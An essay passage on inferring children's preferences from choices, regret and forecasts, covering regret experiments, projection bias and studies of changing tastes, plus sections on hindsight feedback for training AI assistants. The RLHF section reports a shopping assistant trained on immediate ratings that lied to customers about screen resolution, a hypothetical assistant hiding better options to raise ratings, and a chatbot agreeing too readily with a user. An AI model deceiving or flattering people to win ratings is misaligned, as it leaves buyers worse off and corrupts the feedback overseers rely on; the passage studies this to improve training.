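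The best reply is that people sometimes do treat themselves as an opponent or an employee. They hide biscuits from themselves, promise themselves a treat for finishing a chore, and pay to have chocolate locked away. A model with parts predicts this behaviour more naturally than a model of one consistent chooser. It also gives an observer a reason to check things that would otherwise seem irrelevant, such as whether someone who can resist a temptation would still pay to avoid it. This is enough to justify using the model for prediction, just as an engineer might treat a bridge as a handful of beams.

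Predicting a person's choices isn't enough to justify giving the model's parts rights. The two-member pizza committee predicts exactly the same choices if we add a third member who also cares only about mushrooms. But if an assistant settled disagreements by majority vote among the parts, it would now choose mushrooms, although nothing about the person had changed.

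## Regret as evidence of a mistaken choice

An observer often can't tell from choices alone whether a child wanted the two sweets or gave in to them, so the observer might look at how the child feels afterwards. If a six-year-old takes the two sweets, sees the four and is upset, most people would conclude that the child had really wanted the four.

Regret is feeling worse about a choice after learning that another option would have turned out better. Psychologists distinguish it from disappointment, which is wishing that the same choice had turned out better. To feel regret, a child has to compare what happened with what would have happened under the other choice. That is hard for a very young child, so regret probably develops later than simpler emotions such as sadness.

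### The boxes task

Children don't learn the word "regret" until they are about nine, so researchers have to measure the feeling without naming it. *Regret and Decision Making* (McCormack, Feeney and Beck, 2019) describes the usual method, the boxes task. A child picks one of two closed boxes, finds a small prize such as one token, and points to a face on a scale from happy to sad. The experimenter then opens the other box, which holds a better prize, and asks how the child feels now. Researchers count feeling sadder than before as regret. Many studies add a control pair of boxes with identical prizes, to exclude children who would say "sadder" whatever they saw.

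Estimates of when regret begins range from age four or five to nine, partly because researchers use the scales differently. McCormack and colleagues conclude from the research that most children can feel it by six. In a later study, *The Role of Controllability and Foreseeability in Children's Counterfactual Emotions*, Jones, Gautam and Redshaw (2025) tested 144 Australian children aged four to nine. The children found one sticker in each box they picked, then saw that each box they had not picked held five. Only about 40 per cent of the six- and seven-year-olds said they felt sadder, not reliably more than the third expected from random answers. Most eight- and nine-year-olds said they did. The smaller loss may explain part of the difference from earlier studies, several of which set one token against ten.

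Six- and seven-year-olds who don't feel regret can usually still imagine the alternative. In *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?*, O'Connor, McCormack and Feeney (2014) asked 60 children of this age how they would have felt with the other prize, and 52 answered sensibly. Of the other eight, four had shown regret in the boxes task and four had not. Some children seem to imagine the alternative without letting it change how they feel about their own choice.

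Predicting regret is harder than feeling it, and children can't do it reliably until they are about eight. O'Connor, McCormack and colleagues (2015), in *Regret and adaptive decision making in young children*, gave six- and seven-year-olds a medium prize and asked how they would feel about their choice if the best prize turned out to be in the other box. Of 211 children, 75 said sadder, 35 said the same and 101 said happier. The researchers suggest that many children treat more prizes as better, even when someone else keeps them. So an adult who warns a six-year-old "you'll be sorry" is relying on a prediction that most children that age can't make.

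### What children do the next day

If regret is a sign that a child made a mistake, children who feel it should choose differently when they get another chance. O'Connor and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 326 children. On the first day each child did the boxes task twice, once with one token in each box and once with one token in the chosen box and ten in the other. On the second day the experimenter reminded the children which boxes they had picked, told them the prizes were in the same places, and gave them a token for each choice. They could keep the token and open the same box, or give it up to open the other one, which was worthwhile only when the other box held ten tokens.

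The table shows how many children paid to switch to the box with ten tokens.

| Children | Had felt regret | Had not felt regret |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 5, 7 and 9 | 44 of 48 | 19 of 30 |
| Aged 6 to 7 | 37 of 38 | 18 of 32 |
| Aged 6 to 7, second group | 53 of 61 | 36 of 52 |
| Aged 6 to 7, first asked what was in each box | 35 of 36 | 21 of 24 |

Some children just liked switching and also paid to swap one token for one token. In the two middle experiments, 68 and 62 per cent of the children who had felt regret switched only when it benefited them, compared with 31 and 35 per cent of the others. The link held after the researchers adjusted for age and, in the second of these experiments, for vocabulary.

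The last row suggests how regret helps. Nearly every child could remember what the boxes held, and after the experimenter asked about it, most children switched to the better box whether or not they had felt regret. O'Connor and colleagues think that children who feel regret recall the prizes unprompted, while the others need a prompt. Even after the prompt, children who hadn't felt regret were more likely to pay for a pointless swap. But an assistant helping a child choose well may be able to get much of the benefit of regret with a simple reminder.

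### Two sweets, four sweets and a second chance

The sweets case is based on an experiment that also involved a wait. McCormack and colleagues showed six- and seven-year-olds two locked boxes, each with a prize inside. One would unlock when a 30-second sand timer ran out, and the other when a ten-minute timer did. Each child could have only one prize. The quick box held two sweets and the slow box four, but the children didn't know this on the first day.

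*Regret* (Lorimer and Corbett, 2025) reports that 73 per cent of the children did not wait for four sweets. The researchers showed these children the sweets they had missed and asked whether they now felt sadder. The next day the children chose between the same two boxes again, and those who had regretted not waiting were more likely to wait than those who hadn't. A second study found the same link after adjusting for intellectual ability and for how much the children preferred four sweets to two.

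A child who takes the quick box on the first day, regrets it and waits on the second may simply have learned where the four sweets are. The child need not have been weak-willed on the first day, or have changed in values or self-control by the second. A child who doesn't know what is in either box, and has no reason to expect more from the slow one, should open the quick one. Even a hyperbolic discounter with $k = 0.1$ per minute, who prefers four sweets after ten minutes to two after half a minute, should wait with the contents unknown only if they expect the slow box to hold at least 1.9 times as much as the quick one.

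Some children may have guessed that a longer wait meant a better prize, and for them the first day was more of a temptation. Even so, regret in this experiment is mainly evidence of missing information, not of impulse. The experiment doesn't show how common regret is among children who take the two sweets knowing both amounts from the start, or what that regret leads to.

The study also can't show that regret caused the waiting, because the researchers couldn't assign children to feel regret. Children who felt it may have paid more attention to the four sweets in the first place. The link is still interesting because emotion gets in the way of waiting in the model of hot and cool systems, whereas here a painful emotion went with more waiting.

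### From "the child regrets it" to "the child did not want it"

A system that sees a child regret a choice might conclude that the child didn't really want what they chose. This assumes that the child's sadness is about the choice, that it comes from comparing everything that was at stake, and that an option that looks worse afterwards was also the wrong one to pick at the time. Treating the absence of regret as approval requires a further assumption.

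Children are often sad about a bad outcome itself rather than about their choice. In a 2015 study of 229 children by O'Connor and colleagues, some children chose a box, some rolled a die to select one, and others watched the experimenter roll. Children who chose were more likely to feel sadder on seeing the better prize than those who watched the experimenter roll. But even those who watched felt sadder more often than chance, and in every group the sadder children were more likely to switch boxes sensibly the next day. Children who had not chosen may have felt frustration rather than regret, and frustration seems to have been just as useful for learning where the tokens were.

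Younger children may even direct their sadness at the wrong thing. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, a child picked one box and a spinning wheel picked another, and the child lost four stickers if the balls inside didn't match. Either pick could equally have changed the result. Only 22 per cent of four- and five-year-olds who lost said they felt worse about their own pick than the wheel's, compared with 44 per cent of six- and seven-year-olds and 63 per cent of eight- and nine-year-olds. At every age, children who won felt better about their own pick, so some children may just have preferred to take the credit and avoid the blame.

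The experiment with five stickers in the other boxes had a similar purpose. One pair of boxes had windows underneath, and the children had 15 seconds to handle each pair before choosing. Afterwards the experimenter pointed out the windows, so that the children could see they might have known better. These are the percentages who then felt sadder about each choice:

| Age | Boxes with windows | Boxes without windows |
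|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 21% | 31% |
| 6 to 7 | 42% | 40% |
| 8 to 9 | 73% | 52% |

The age difference in responses to the windows was reliable only after the researchers excluded 17 children who couldn't say how they would use the windows next time. If the pattern is real, regret gives some information about whether an eight-year-old could have chosen better, but very little about whether a five-year-old could have.

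A child who has opened the quick box and sees four sweets in the slow one compares two sweets with four, leaving out the ten-minute wait because they never had to sit through it. Their regret therefore shows that they prefer four sweets to two, which nobody doubted, but is much weaker evidence about whether four sweets were worth the wait. Even a steep exponential discounter, who prefers the two sweets however far ahead the choice is made, can feel this regret. Ten minutes after eating the two, this child would rather have the four that anyone who waited can now eat immediately. The child's choice the next day is better evidence because it includes the wait again.

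A choice can also look worse afterwards without having been a mistake. McCormack and colleagues describe a version of the boxes task in which a safe box held seven or ten tokens and a risky box held one or 16, with equal chances. Most six- and seven-year-olds who chose the risky box and got the poor prize felt regret, but both boxes were worth 8.5 tokens on average. A system that treated regret as proof of a mistake would call the same choice mistaken when the child got one token and fine when the child got 16.

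People can learn the wrong lesson from this kind of regret. In *Once bitten, twice shy*, Marcatto, Cosulich and Ferrante (2015) had 105 Italian students play a rigged game of blackjack, in which players try to get as close as possible to 21 without going over. Everyone reached 18 in the first round. Ten of the 13 kinds of card would have taken them over 21, and 90 students correctly stopped. The dealer then won with 19. The computer showed half of the 90 that the next card would have been a two, which would have won them the game, and showed the others an eight, which would have lost it anyway. In the next round everyone had 18 again. Of the students who had seen the two, 44 per cent took another card, compared with 24 per cent of the others.

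That difference only just reached statistical significance, but a second experiment with different students had a similar result. After the blackjack round, students turned over cards worth half a euro each, knowing that one card in ten would lose them everything. The best plan was to stop after five. Students who had seen the winning card turned over seven on average, and 56 per cent went on until they hit the losing card, compared with 20 per cent of the students who had seen the eight. Regret about stopping in the first game seems to have made them reluctant to stop in the second. A preference learner that treated their new choices as a considered correction of the old ones would mistake worse choices for better ones.

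The blackjack experiment also shows how easily someone else can produce regret. Both groups had made the same choice and lost the same game, and only the card they saw on the screen differed. Average regret, on a scale from one to seven, was 3.2 among those who saw the two and 1.3 among those who saw the eight. Children can be influenced in the same way. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment in which children spun one of two wheels of fortune. Those aged about six and over felt worse about a bad result if they also saw what the other wheel would have given them.

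In most of the boxes experiments, the children regretted a mistake they couldn't have avoided. In O'Connor's version, each coloured box in the unequal pair contained both a small box with one token and a small box with ten. The experimenter told them apart by touch, and always took one token from the box the child had picked and ten from the other. This is a sensible way to run an experiment, but a shop or an app could also create regret on purpose. An app's designers can show the prizes other players won in another game to get a child to try it, or leave them out to keep the child playing the current one. In the piano case, nobody can see what would have happened if the child had kept playing, so how much the child regrets giving up may depend on whether a cousin has just played beautifully at a family party.

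Regret can reflect a value that the original choice didn't seem to involve. In an experiment described by McCormack and colleagues, children had one more sticker than they needed to win a prize, and most kept it instead of giving it to the next player. They then learned that it was the one the next child was missing. Five- and six-year-olds didn't seem to feel regret, but children a year older did, and those who felt it were kinder in a separate task. The children who felt regret had still wanted the sticker, but they also cared about the other child once they knew that child needed it.

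Finally, a child who feels no regret doesn't necessarily approve of the choice. All the children in the sticker experiment with the windows said they would take the fuller boxes next time, including those who didn't feel any sadder. Suppose an observer initially thinks a child is equally likely to have preferred five stickers or been content with one, and assumes that a contented child would never report feeling sadder. If a four- or five-year-old then reports feeling no sadder about the box with a window, the observer should still give a 44 per cent chance that the child preferred five. For an eight- or nine-year-old, the figure would be 21 per cent. So the absence of regret is weak evidence of contentment in an older child and almost no evidence in a younger one. A system that treated a lack of regret as approval would make most of its mistakes with the youngest children, who are also the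 least able to correct it.

Regret is most informative when the child knew the options, could have chosen otherwise, and would choose differently if faced with the same trade-off again. Otherwise, it is better to treat regret as a reason to ask the child about the choice than as proof that the choice was mistaken.

### Ratings after the outcome

Developers of AI assistants face the same problem when they decide when to ask people for feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models on people's ratings, people usually rate an answer right after they read it. If the answer is advice about what to buy, they have to rate it by how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that expectation.

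Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting hindsight feedback, meaning ratings that people give after they know the consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates them. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is in whose beliefs the expected value depends on:

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

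Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution the customer needs, and $U(s)$ is how well things go for the customer in that state. $b$ is the customer's belief after the conversation, and $P$ is the simulator's belief, which doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer.

Suppose a television has a 10 per cent chance of meeting the customer's needs, and buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The purchase is worth −0.8 on average. If the assistant persuades the customer that the chance is 90 per cent, the customer expects 0.8, so immediate feedback rewards the lie. Hindsight feedback averages −0.8 whatever the assistant says. If an inaccurate simulator puts the chance at 30 per cent, hindsight feedback averages −0.4, which is too high, but the assistant still can't raise it by lying.

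Liang and colleagues trained small open models as shopping assistants, using a larger language model to simulate the customers and the outcomes. Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered the real value of the customers' decisions to below zero. In one example, the assistant told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two televisions had one, when neither did. Training on hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and real value.

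The researchers then tested two of the trained assistants on 200 people. Each person had a requirement to meet, talked to one of the assistants, and decided whether to buy a product. They immediately rated the service from one to five. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret. On their scale of real value, a suitable product at the lowest price scores 1, buying nothing scores 0, and an unsuitable product scores −1.

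| Feedback used in training | Immediate rating | Later rating | Real value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a company that collected only these would not know that one of its assistants was leaving people worse off than if they had bought nothing. This is strong evidence that it matters when people are asked. It is also an unusually easy case for hindsight, because the researchers gave people their requirements. Nobody's wants could change between the two ratings, and people could only go wrong by believing something false about the product. The later rating is better because people knew more when they gave it. We can't tell from this experiment which rating to prefer when someone knew all the facts and chose on impulse, or when the person's tastes have changed.

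Hindsight ratings also have flaws. People who bought nothing received no new information, so if an assistant talked someone out of a good purchase, that person would never find out. Luck causes the same trouble as in the boxes task. Averaging over many cases removes the effect of luck, but only if the ratings reflect how much people gained or lost. Suppose an assistant can recommend a box that always holds eight tokens, or one that holds seven tokens nine times out of ten and 27 the rest of the time. The second holds nine tokens on average. But if children only say whether they wish they had taken the other box, 90 per cent of those with the second box will say yes, and the assistant will learn to recommend the first.

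The method also depends on keeping the simulated outcomes separate from the assistant's conversation with the user. If the assistant could choose which outcomes people saw before giving their ratings, it would have the same power as the blackjack computer, and training would reward it for hiding the better options people had missed.

Collecting later judgements is messier in ordinary life. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, then to rate it again when a seemingly related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Eight adults used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, an average of 44 hours apart.

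Most changes were for the worse. Ratings of trust fell in 32 cases and rose in eight, and ratings of relevance fell in 36 and rose in 18. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, and only narrowly ($p = 0.045$). This is weak evidence because the researchers tested five measures on eight people. The participants' explanations are more useful than the averages. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that the policy no longer applied. Another gave a higher rating after reading several papers on the subject. A third said the repeated questions had made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed with them.

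The last of these differs from the other two because the person hadn't learned how anything turned out, and being asked had changed their judgement. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't claim that the later rating is the correct one, and the extension can't confirm that the person acted on the advice. To use such data, a preference learner would need to know why a rating changed. The later rating should replace the earlier one if the person discovered that the policy was out of date, but not if they were in a worse mood on Thursday than on Tuesday.

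### Regret as a number

Researchers in machine learning also use the word "regret" for something that nobody has to feel. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), it is the difference between the best result available and the result to expect after a particular step:

$$\text{Regret}(s, a) = V^*(s) - Q^{\mu}(s, a)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the value of acting as well as possible from situation $s$, and $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ is the value of taking step $a$ and then continuing in the usual way, $\mu$. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, "regret" often means the total of such shortfalls over many rounds of learning.

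The regret of a choice depends on what the child usually does afterwards. Suppose a child can have two sweets at any time or four after ten minutes, and that we ignore the cost of waiting. If the child always gives up after eight minutes and takes the two, starting to wait has a regret of $4 - 2 = 2$, even though it is the right first step. If the child always holds out, the same step has a regret of zero.

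Kim and colleagues argue that people's ratings reflect this quantity better than they reflect reward so far. On this view, a person who reads half a solution to a maths problem judges it by where it seems to be heading and by what the writer could have done instead. When they trained language models on this assumption, their smaller model answered 80.5 per cent of a set of school maths problems correctly, compared with 77.3 per cent for a standard method of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Another existing method scored 79.7 per cent, and slightly outperformed theirs on the same problems with a larger model. The "preferred" solutions in these experiments were the correct ones, so the results show that the formula is useful for training, but they are weak evidence about how people form their judgements. For young children the assumption looks doubtful, because many six-year-olds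 fail to compare their own choice with the alternative even when both are in front of them.

Technical regret can differ completely from felt regret. A four-year-old who picks one sticker when five were on offer has a technical regret of four stickers but may feel happy. A student who stops at 18 in blackjack and loses has a technical regret of zero but may feel terrible. Technical regret also can't establish what a child wanted, because someone has to assign values to the options before calculating it. Taking the two sweets has a regret of zero if we value sweets as the impulsive six-year-old does at the table, with $k = 0.2$, but a regret of two sweets if we count every sweet equally whenever it arrives.

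## Changing tastes and children's forecasts of them

Regret is a comparison of two options using the tastes a child already has. In the drink case, the tastes themselves will probably change, so anyone planning for the adult that the four-year-old will become has to decide how much to trust the child's forecast of always preferring Kool-Aid to coffee.

### What children expect to like

Bélanger and colleagues asked 240 children aged three to five about pairs of items, one meant to appeal to children and one to adults, such as Play-Doh and crossword puzzles. Some children chose what they would like best when they were "all grown up". Others chose what a grown-up likes now, and in the later experiments some chose what another child of their age would like as a grown-up. They left out any pair in which a child already preferred the adult item, such as coffee, because choosing it again would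 not show foresight.

A child who guessed would pick the adult item half the time. In the first experiment, three-year-olds picked it for their future selves 28 per cent of the time, four-year-olds 57 per cent and five-year-olds 84 per cent. Only the five-year-olds were reliably above chance. The three-year-olds were reliably below it, so they were carrying their present tastes forward rather than guessing. Three-year-olds who chose for a grown-up picked the adult item 68 per cent of the time, so children of that age did know something about what adults like.

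Ding, Miller and Clayton (2023), in *Inhibition and cognitive flexibility are related to prediction of one's own future*, gave a similar task to 92 British and 90 Chinese children, using items suited to each country. The table shows how often each of these two groups picked the adult item, along with the same figures for the second and third experiments by Bélanger and colleagues.

| Age | Bélanger: self | Bélanger: another child | Britain: self | Britain: another child | China: self | China: another child |
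|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 48% | 47% | 63% | 36% | 57% |
| 4 | 50% | 83% | 59% | 83% | 56% | 74% |
| 5 | 90% | 94% | 86% | 87% | 95% | 97% |

British three-year-olds did better than Chinese three-year-olds, but children in the two countries did not differ reliably at four or five. The samples weren't matched for family background, so the gap at three may have little to do with culture.

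Self-control might help children set their present tastes aside, but it seems to explain only a small part of how well they forecast their future ones. Ding and colleagues found that children who scored higher on tests of inhibition and of switching between rules made better forecasts for themselves, after adjusting for age and for knowledge of what adults like. But the correlations were only about 0.17 and 0.16, and the Chinese children did better than the British ones on some of these tests without making better forecasts.

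None of these researchers followed the children into adulthood. They counted an answer as correct if it matched what adults typically like, but plenty of adults dislike coffee, and a four-year-old who expects always to prefer Play-Doh to crosswords may turn out to be right. The experiments therefore measure whether children expect to like what adults typically like, and can't show how well any particular child predicts their own tastes.

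### Judging for another child

In the samples from all three countries, children changed the answer more readily when asked about someone else's future. In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Children’s Reasoning about Future Preferences*, Lee and Atance (2016) tested whether this advantage depends on who the other child is. In their first study, 49 three- and four-year-olds answered for themselves, for a child described as very like them, or for a child described as different. On a scale where 1 means always choosing the adult item, the average scores were 0.18 for themselves, 0.63 for the similar child and 0.64 for the different one. In a second study, 81 children averaged 0.21 for themselves, 0.37 for a friend and 0.48 for a child they didn't know.

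The children scored well below chance when predicting their own tastes, and none of their scores for other children was reliably above chance. So the scores don't show that these children could predict another child's tastes. They avoided the systematic error when predicting for others, but many may have been guessing.

Children's low scores when predicting their own preferences may be partly due to question order, because Lee and Atance always asked about the future first. In the first experiment by Bélanger and colleagues, children who began by saying what they currently liked scored 0.75 on the later questions, compared with 0.57 for those who began with questions about the future or the adult. Ding and colleagues found the same advantage. Saying "I like Kool-Aid now" may make it easier for children to give a different answer about the future.

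The advantage of judging for someone else is also narrow. Atance, Rutt and colleagues (2021), in *Young children's future-oriented reasoning for self and other*, gave 158 preschoolers four tasks and found the advantage only in the task about future tastes. Judging for someone else made no reliable difference when children chose between a treat now and more tomorrow, packed for an imaginary trip, or picked the key to a box of sweets. Tastes may be harder to forecast because children regard them as part of who they are.

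Another possibility is that children can picture themselves as adults but have trouble picturing different feelings. In *An Ownership-Advantage in Preschoolers’ Future-Oriented Thinking* (Goulding, Atance and Friedman, 2018), 120 children were asked which of two objects they would have, or which they would like, when they grew up. Among three-year-olds, 63 per cent said they would have an adult's bicycle rather than a child's, but only 20 per cent said they would like it better. The pattern was the same but weaker across the six pairs of objects. Four-year-olds chose the adult object more often than chance even when asked what they would like, so the age at which children succeed depends partly on the items and the wording.

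These findings suggest that an assistant could get more grown-up answers from a four-year-old by asking what another child will like later. But those answers would mostly show what the child knows about adults' tastes, which the assistant could learn more reliably from adults. It still would not know whether this particular child will grow up to drink coffee.

### Projection bias

The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed a formula for this kind of error, which they call projection bias. A person predicting how much they will enjoy something mixes their future enjoyment with their present enjoyment:

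$$\tilde{u}(c, s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s) + \alpha\,u(c,s')$$

Here $c$ is what the person will consume, $s$ is their state or taste at that later time, and $s'$ is their state or taste now. The weight $\alpha$ measures the bias and is separate from the $\alpha$ in the softmax rule. At $\alpha = 0$ the prediction is correct, and at $\alpha = 1$ the person expects to feel exactly as they do today.

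In the drink case, suppose the child currently enjoys Kool-Aid at 8 out of 10 and coffee at 1, and as an adult will enjoy Kool-Aid at 3 and coffee at 7. The child's predictions are then $3 + 5\alpha$ for Kool-Aid and $7 - 6\alpha$ for coffee. The child says "Kool-Aid" whenever $\alpha$ is above 4/11, or about 0.36.

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the predictions are 5.5 for Kool-Aid and 4 for coffee. This child picks Kool-Aid, just like a child who can't imagine their tastes changing at all, so we can't tell from the choice alone that this child expects to like coffee much more than they do now.

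It might explain a result from Atance and colleagues. When children had to choose between the two kinds of item, they picked the adult one 37 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked only about the adult items, such as whether they or another child would like coffee as a grown-up, children said yes 80 per cent of the time. If the child in the example counts anything above 3 as "liking", they would say yes to coffee and still choose Kool-Aid. However, the simpler question may just remind children that grown-ups drink coffee. Bélanger and colleagues suggest asking children to point to a happier or sadder face for each item, which would help distinguish these explanations.

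An observer who knew $\alpha$ could try to undo the bias. If a child with $\alpha = 0.5$ rates future coffee at 4 and present coffee at 1, the formula gives a future enjoyment of $(4 - 0.5)/0.5 = 7$. But dividing by $1-\alpha$ magnifies errors in the rating of future coffee. If that rating is one point too high, the estimate is two points too high at $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten points too high at $\alpha = 0.9$.

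The formula also assumes that the forecast is based partly on knowledge of the child's true future taste. A four-year-old has no such knowledge and can only draw on what adults in general seem to like. Correcting the forecast would therefore recover the child's idea of what a typical adult likes, which is not much use to the observer.

### Thirsty today, water tomorrow

The same formula can describe changes that last an hour. In *Preschoolers' Current Desires Warp Their Choices for the Future*, Atance and Meltzoff made children thirsty by letting them eat pretzels during a story, then asked whether they would want pretzels or water the next day. Of the 12 thirsty children, 11 said water, compared with two of the 12 who had not eaten pretzels. There was no clear difference between ages three and five, although five-year-olds predict well that they will like coffee as adults. Knowing how adults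 differ from children doesn't seem to help a child foresee that thirst will pass.

Projection bias suggests that the children's own thirst distorted their forecasts. Martin-Ordas and Atance (2021), in *What will you want tomorrow?*, tested this by making the experimenter thirsty instead. She told children that she liked crisps more than water, but that she had just eaten a bag of crisps and was very thirsty. Only 36 to 38 per cent of children in each age group said she would want crisps tomorrow, about the same percentage as said she would want them right now. When she did not mention thirst, 54 to 76 per cent said she would want crisps tomorrow. Of the adults told that she was thirsty, 92 per cent correctly said she would want crisps the next day.

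The children hadn't eaten the crisps, so their own thirst can't be the whole explanation. Martin-Ordas and Atance conclude that preschoolers also have trouble understanding that thirst comes and goes, or using that fact. Some children may have thought she would go without a drink until the next day, but that probably doesn't explain most of the answers. Adults succeeded here, but they can show the bias too. In another study, adults who had eaten pretzels themselves made much the same error as children.

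A preference learner can handle thirst more easily than a change of taste because it can wait for the thirst to pass. In an experiment by Caitlin Mahy that Martin-Ordas and Atance describe, children who had eaten pretzels drank some water, and the researcher then asked them again what they would want tomorrow. They switched back to pretzels, so their earlier answer reflected thirst rather than a change of taste.

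### How tastes do change

Children's tastes also change in lasting ways. When people try the same drink at several levels of sweetness, children tend to choose a sweeter one than adults do, and the preference for very sweet things declines during adolescence. The four-year-old who outgrows Kool-Aid won't necessarily have learned anything new about it, since it may taste just as they remember but now be too sweet for them.

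Experience can also change what children like. Many come to accept a vegetable they dislike after tasting a little of it repeatedly, often around ten times. In a typical experiment, parents offer a small taste every day for a week or two, and their children usually end up liking the vegetable more, and eating more of it, than children who had no extra tastes. Some of this change may come from better information, because a wary child learns that the vegetable is safe. But one mouthful is enough to find out what it tastes like, so if a child's enjoyment keeps rising over the next nine, the taste itself has probably become more pleasant to them.

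Restricting a food can make children want it more. In some experiments, children could see a snack in a clear jar but were allowed to eat it for only a few minutes, while a similar snack was freely available. They talked about the restricted snack more and tried harder to get it. This is evidence that restriction makes children want a food more at the time, but weaker evidence that it gives them a lasting taste for it. A system that counted requests might infer that a child loves biscuits when the child mainly dislikes being denied them.

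A carer who decides what to offer therefore partly decides what the child will like. Suppose a meal-planning app predicts that a girl will never enjoy broccoli, and so never suggests it. Without the ten tastes that might have changed her mind, she may well go on disliking it, and the prediction will look accurate. The app could check by occasionally offering broccoli. No forecast can settle whether the preference she would acquire should count for more than the one she has now.

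### Do adults expect to stay the same?

Adults seem to make a similar mistake. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described an "end of history illusion" after surveying more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some people reported how much their personality, values and preferences had changed over the previous ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. At every age, the first group reported more change than the second group predicted.

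One objection is that people may exaggerate how much they have changed. If so, part of the gap comes from faulty memory rather than faulty prediction. A better test would compare people's predictions with what the same people say ten years later.

People may also expect their tastes to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman rates jazz 5 out of 10 and thinks she is equally likely to rate it 3 or 7 in ten years. Her best single guess is 5. A researcher comparing that guess with her present rating would conclude that she expects no change, although she is certain her rating will move by two points. This objection is much weaker in the drink case, because children can see that adults drink coffee and rarely drink Kool-Aid, and so can tell which way their tastes are likely to change.

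### Telling change from noise

A system that follows someone for years will see their answers change, and has to work out why. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in adults' moral judgements. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children they had and how many years of life they stood to gain. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions.

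People changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Keswani and colleagues argue that this is not just random noise, because people were less consistent on pairs they found harder and when they took more factors into account. I don't think the link with difficulty shows this, because under the softmax rule, a person whose values never change will still switch more often between options that are close in value. For example, someone who always has an 80 per cent chance of picking patient A will pick the other patient 20 per cent of the time.

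The researchers' other measure is more useful. They fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and checked how well the models from different sessions agreed. If people's answers varied only through noise, the agreement should be about the same however far apart the sessions were. It fell slightly as the gap grew, with a correlation of −0.12, which is weak evidence of real change.

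Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median on both measures.

| Repeated answers | Fitted model | People | A possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Settled preferences |
| Steady | Changing | 49 | Simplifying how they decide, through fatigue or a clearer view |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Stable preferences with noisy or difficult choices |
| Unsteady | Changing | 153 | Changing priorities, or a great deal of noise |

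Models trained on each person's own choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for the last group than for the first, compared with 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together. Predictions for the last group also tended to get worse as more time passed after training, which again suggests that something was changing. But a person who answers erratically will also produce a different fitted model each time, especially with only 60 choices to fit, so instability on both measures is weaker evidence of change than it appears. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't explain why someone's preferences changed, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

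Repeating questions at different intervals would work well for children's tastes. Suppose a system regularly asks a child to choose between Kool-Aid and milk. Two answers from the same afternoon disagree 10 per cent of the time, which is a fair estimate of noise. Answers from different days in the same month disagree 20 per cent of the time, and passing states such as thirst could account for the increase. Answers two years apart disagree 60 per cent of the time. If the child's chance of choosing each drink had stayed the same, independent answers could not disagree more than half the time on average, so there has probably been a lasting change.

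The child's switch from Kool-Aid to milk could still be due to better information. Perhaps they have learned that Kool-Aid is bad for their teeth, and would have chosen milk two years ago if they had known. The system could ask which drink they would want if both were equally healthy. If they go back to Kool-Aid, their beliefs have changed but their taste has stayed much the same. If they still want milk because Kool-Aid is now too sweet, a change in taste is more likely.

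### What "I will always want this" is worth

We can roughly bound how much the four-year-old's forecast tells us about the adult. In the first study by Lee and Atance, three- and four-year-olds kept their present favourite about 82 per cent of the time when they chose for their future selves. If one child in five will still prefer Kool-Aid to coffee as an adult, and every one of those children forecasts this, they would make up at most 0.20/0.82, or 24 per cent, of the children who make that forecast. Hearing the forecast should raise the observer's probability that the child will still prefer Kool-Aid from 20 per cent to no more than 24 per cent.

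The same limit doesn't apply to five-year-olds, who seldom say they will keep their childish tastes. A five-year-old who insists on Kool-Aid might know something about themselves, or might just be stubborn. We could find out which only by following such children for many years.

A child's forecast is much better evidence about the present than about the future. Young children who prefer Kool-Aid now usually say that they will prefer it later, so "I will always want this" is a fairly reliable sign that they like it now. It may also reflect a momentary want, as it did for the thirsty children who asked for water tomorrow, and asking again on another day would help tell the two apart. To predict what the child will drink at thirty, a preference learner should rely mainly on how other people's tastes have changed between four and thirty, and keep checking as this child grows up.

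## Present wants and wants on reflection

Even if we knew that the four-year-old in the drink case would prefer coffee at thirty, that would be no reason to serve coffee this afternoon. The child's present taste determines which drink the child will enjoy now, and the adult the child will become loses almost nothing if the child has Kool-Aid. The piano case is harder because that adult may lose something if the child gives up lessons at seven, so we need to know how much the present want should count.

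### Enjoyment now

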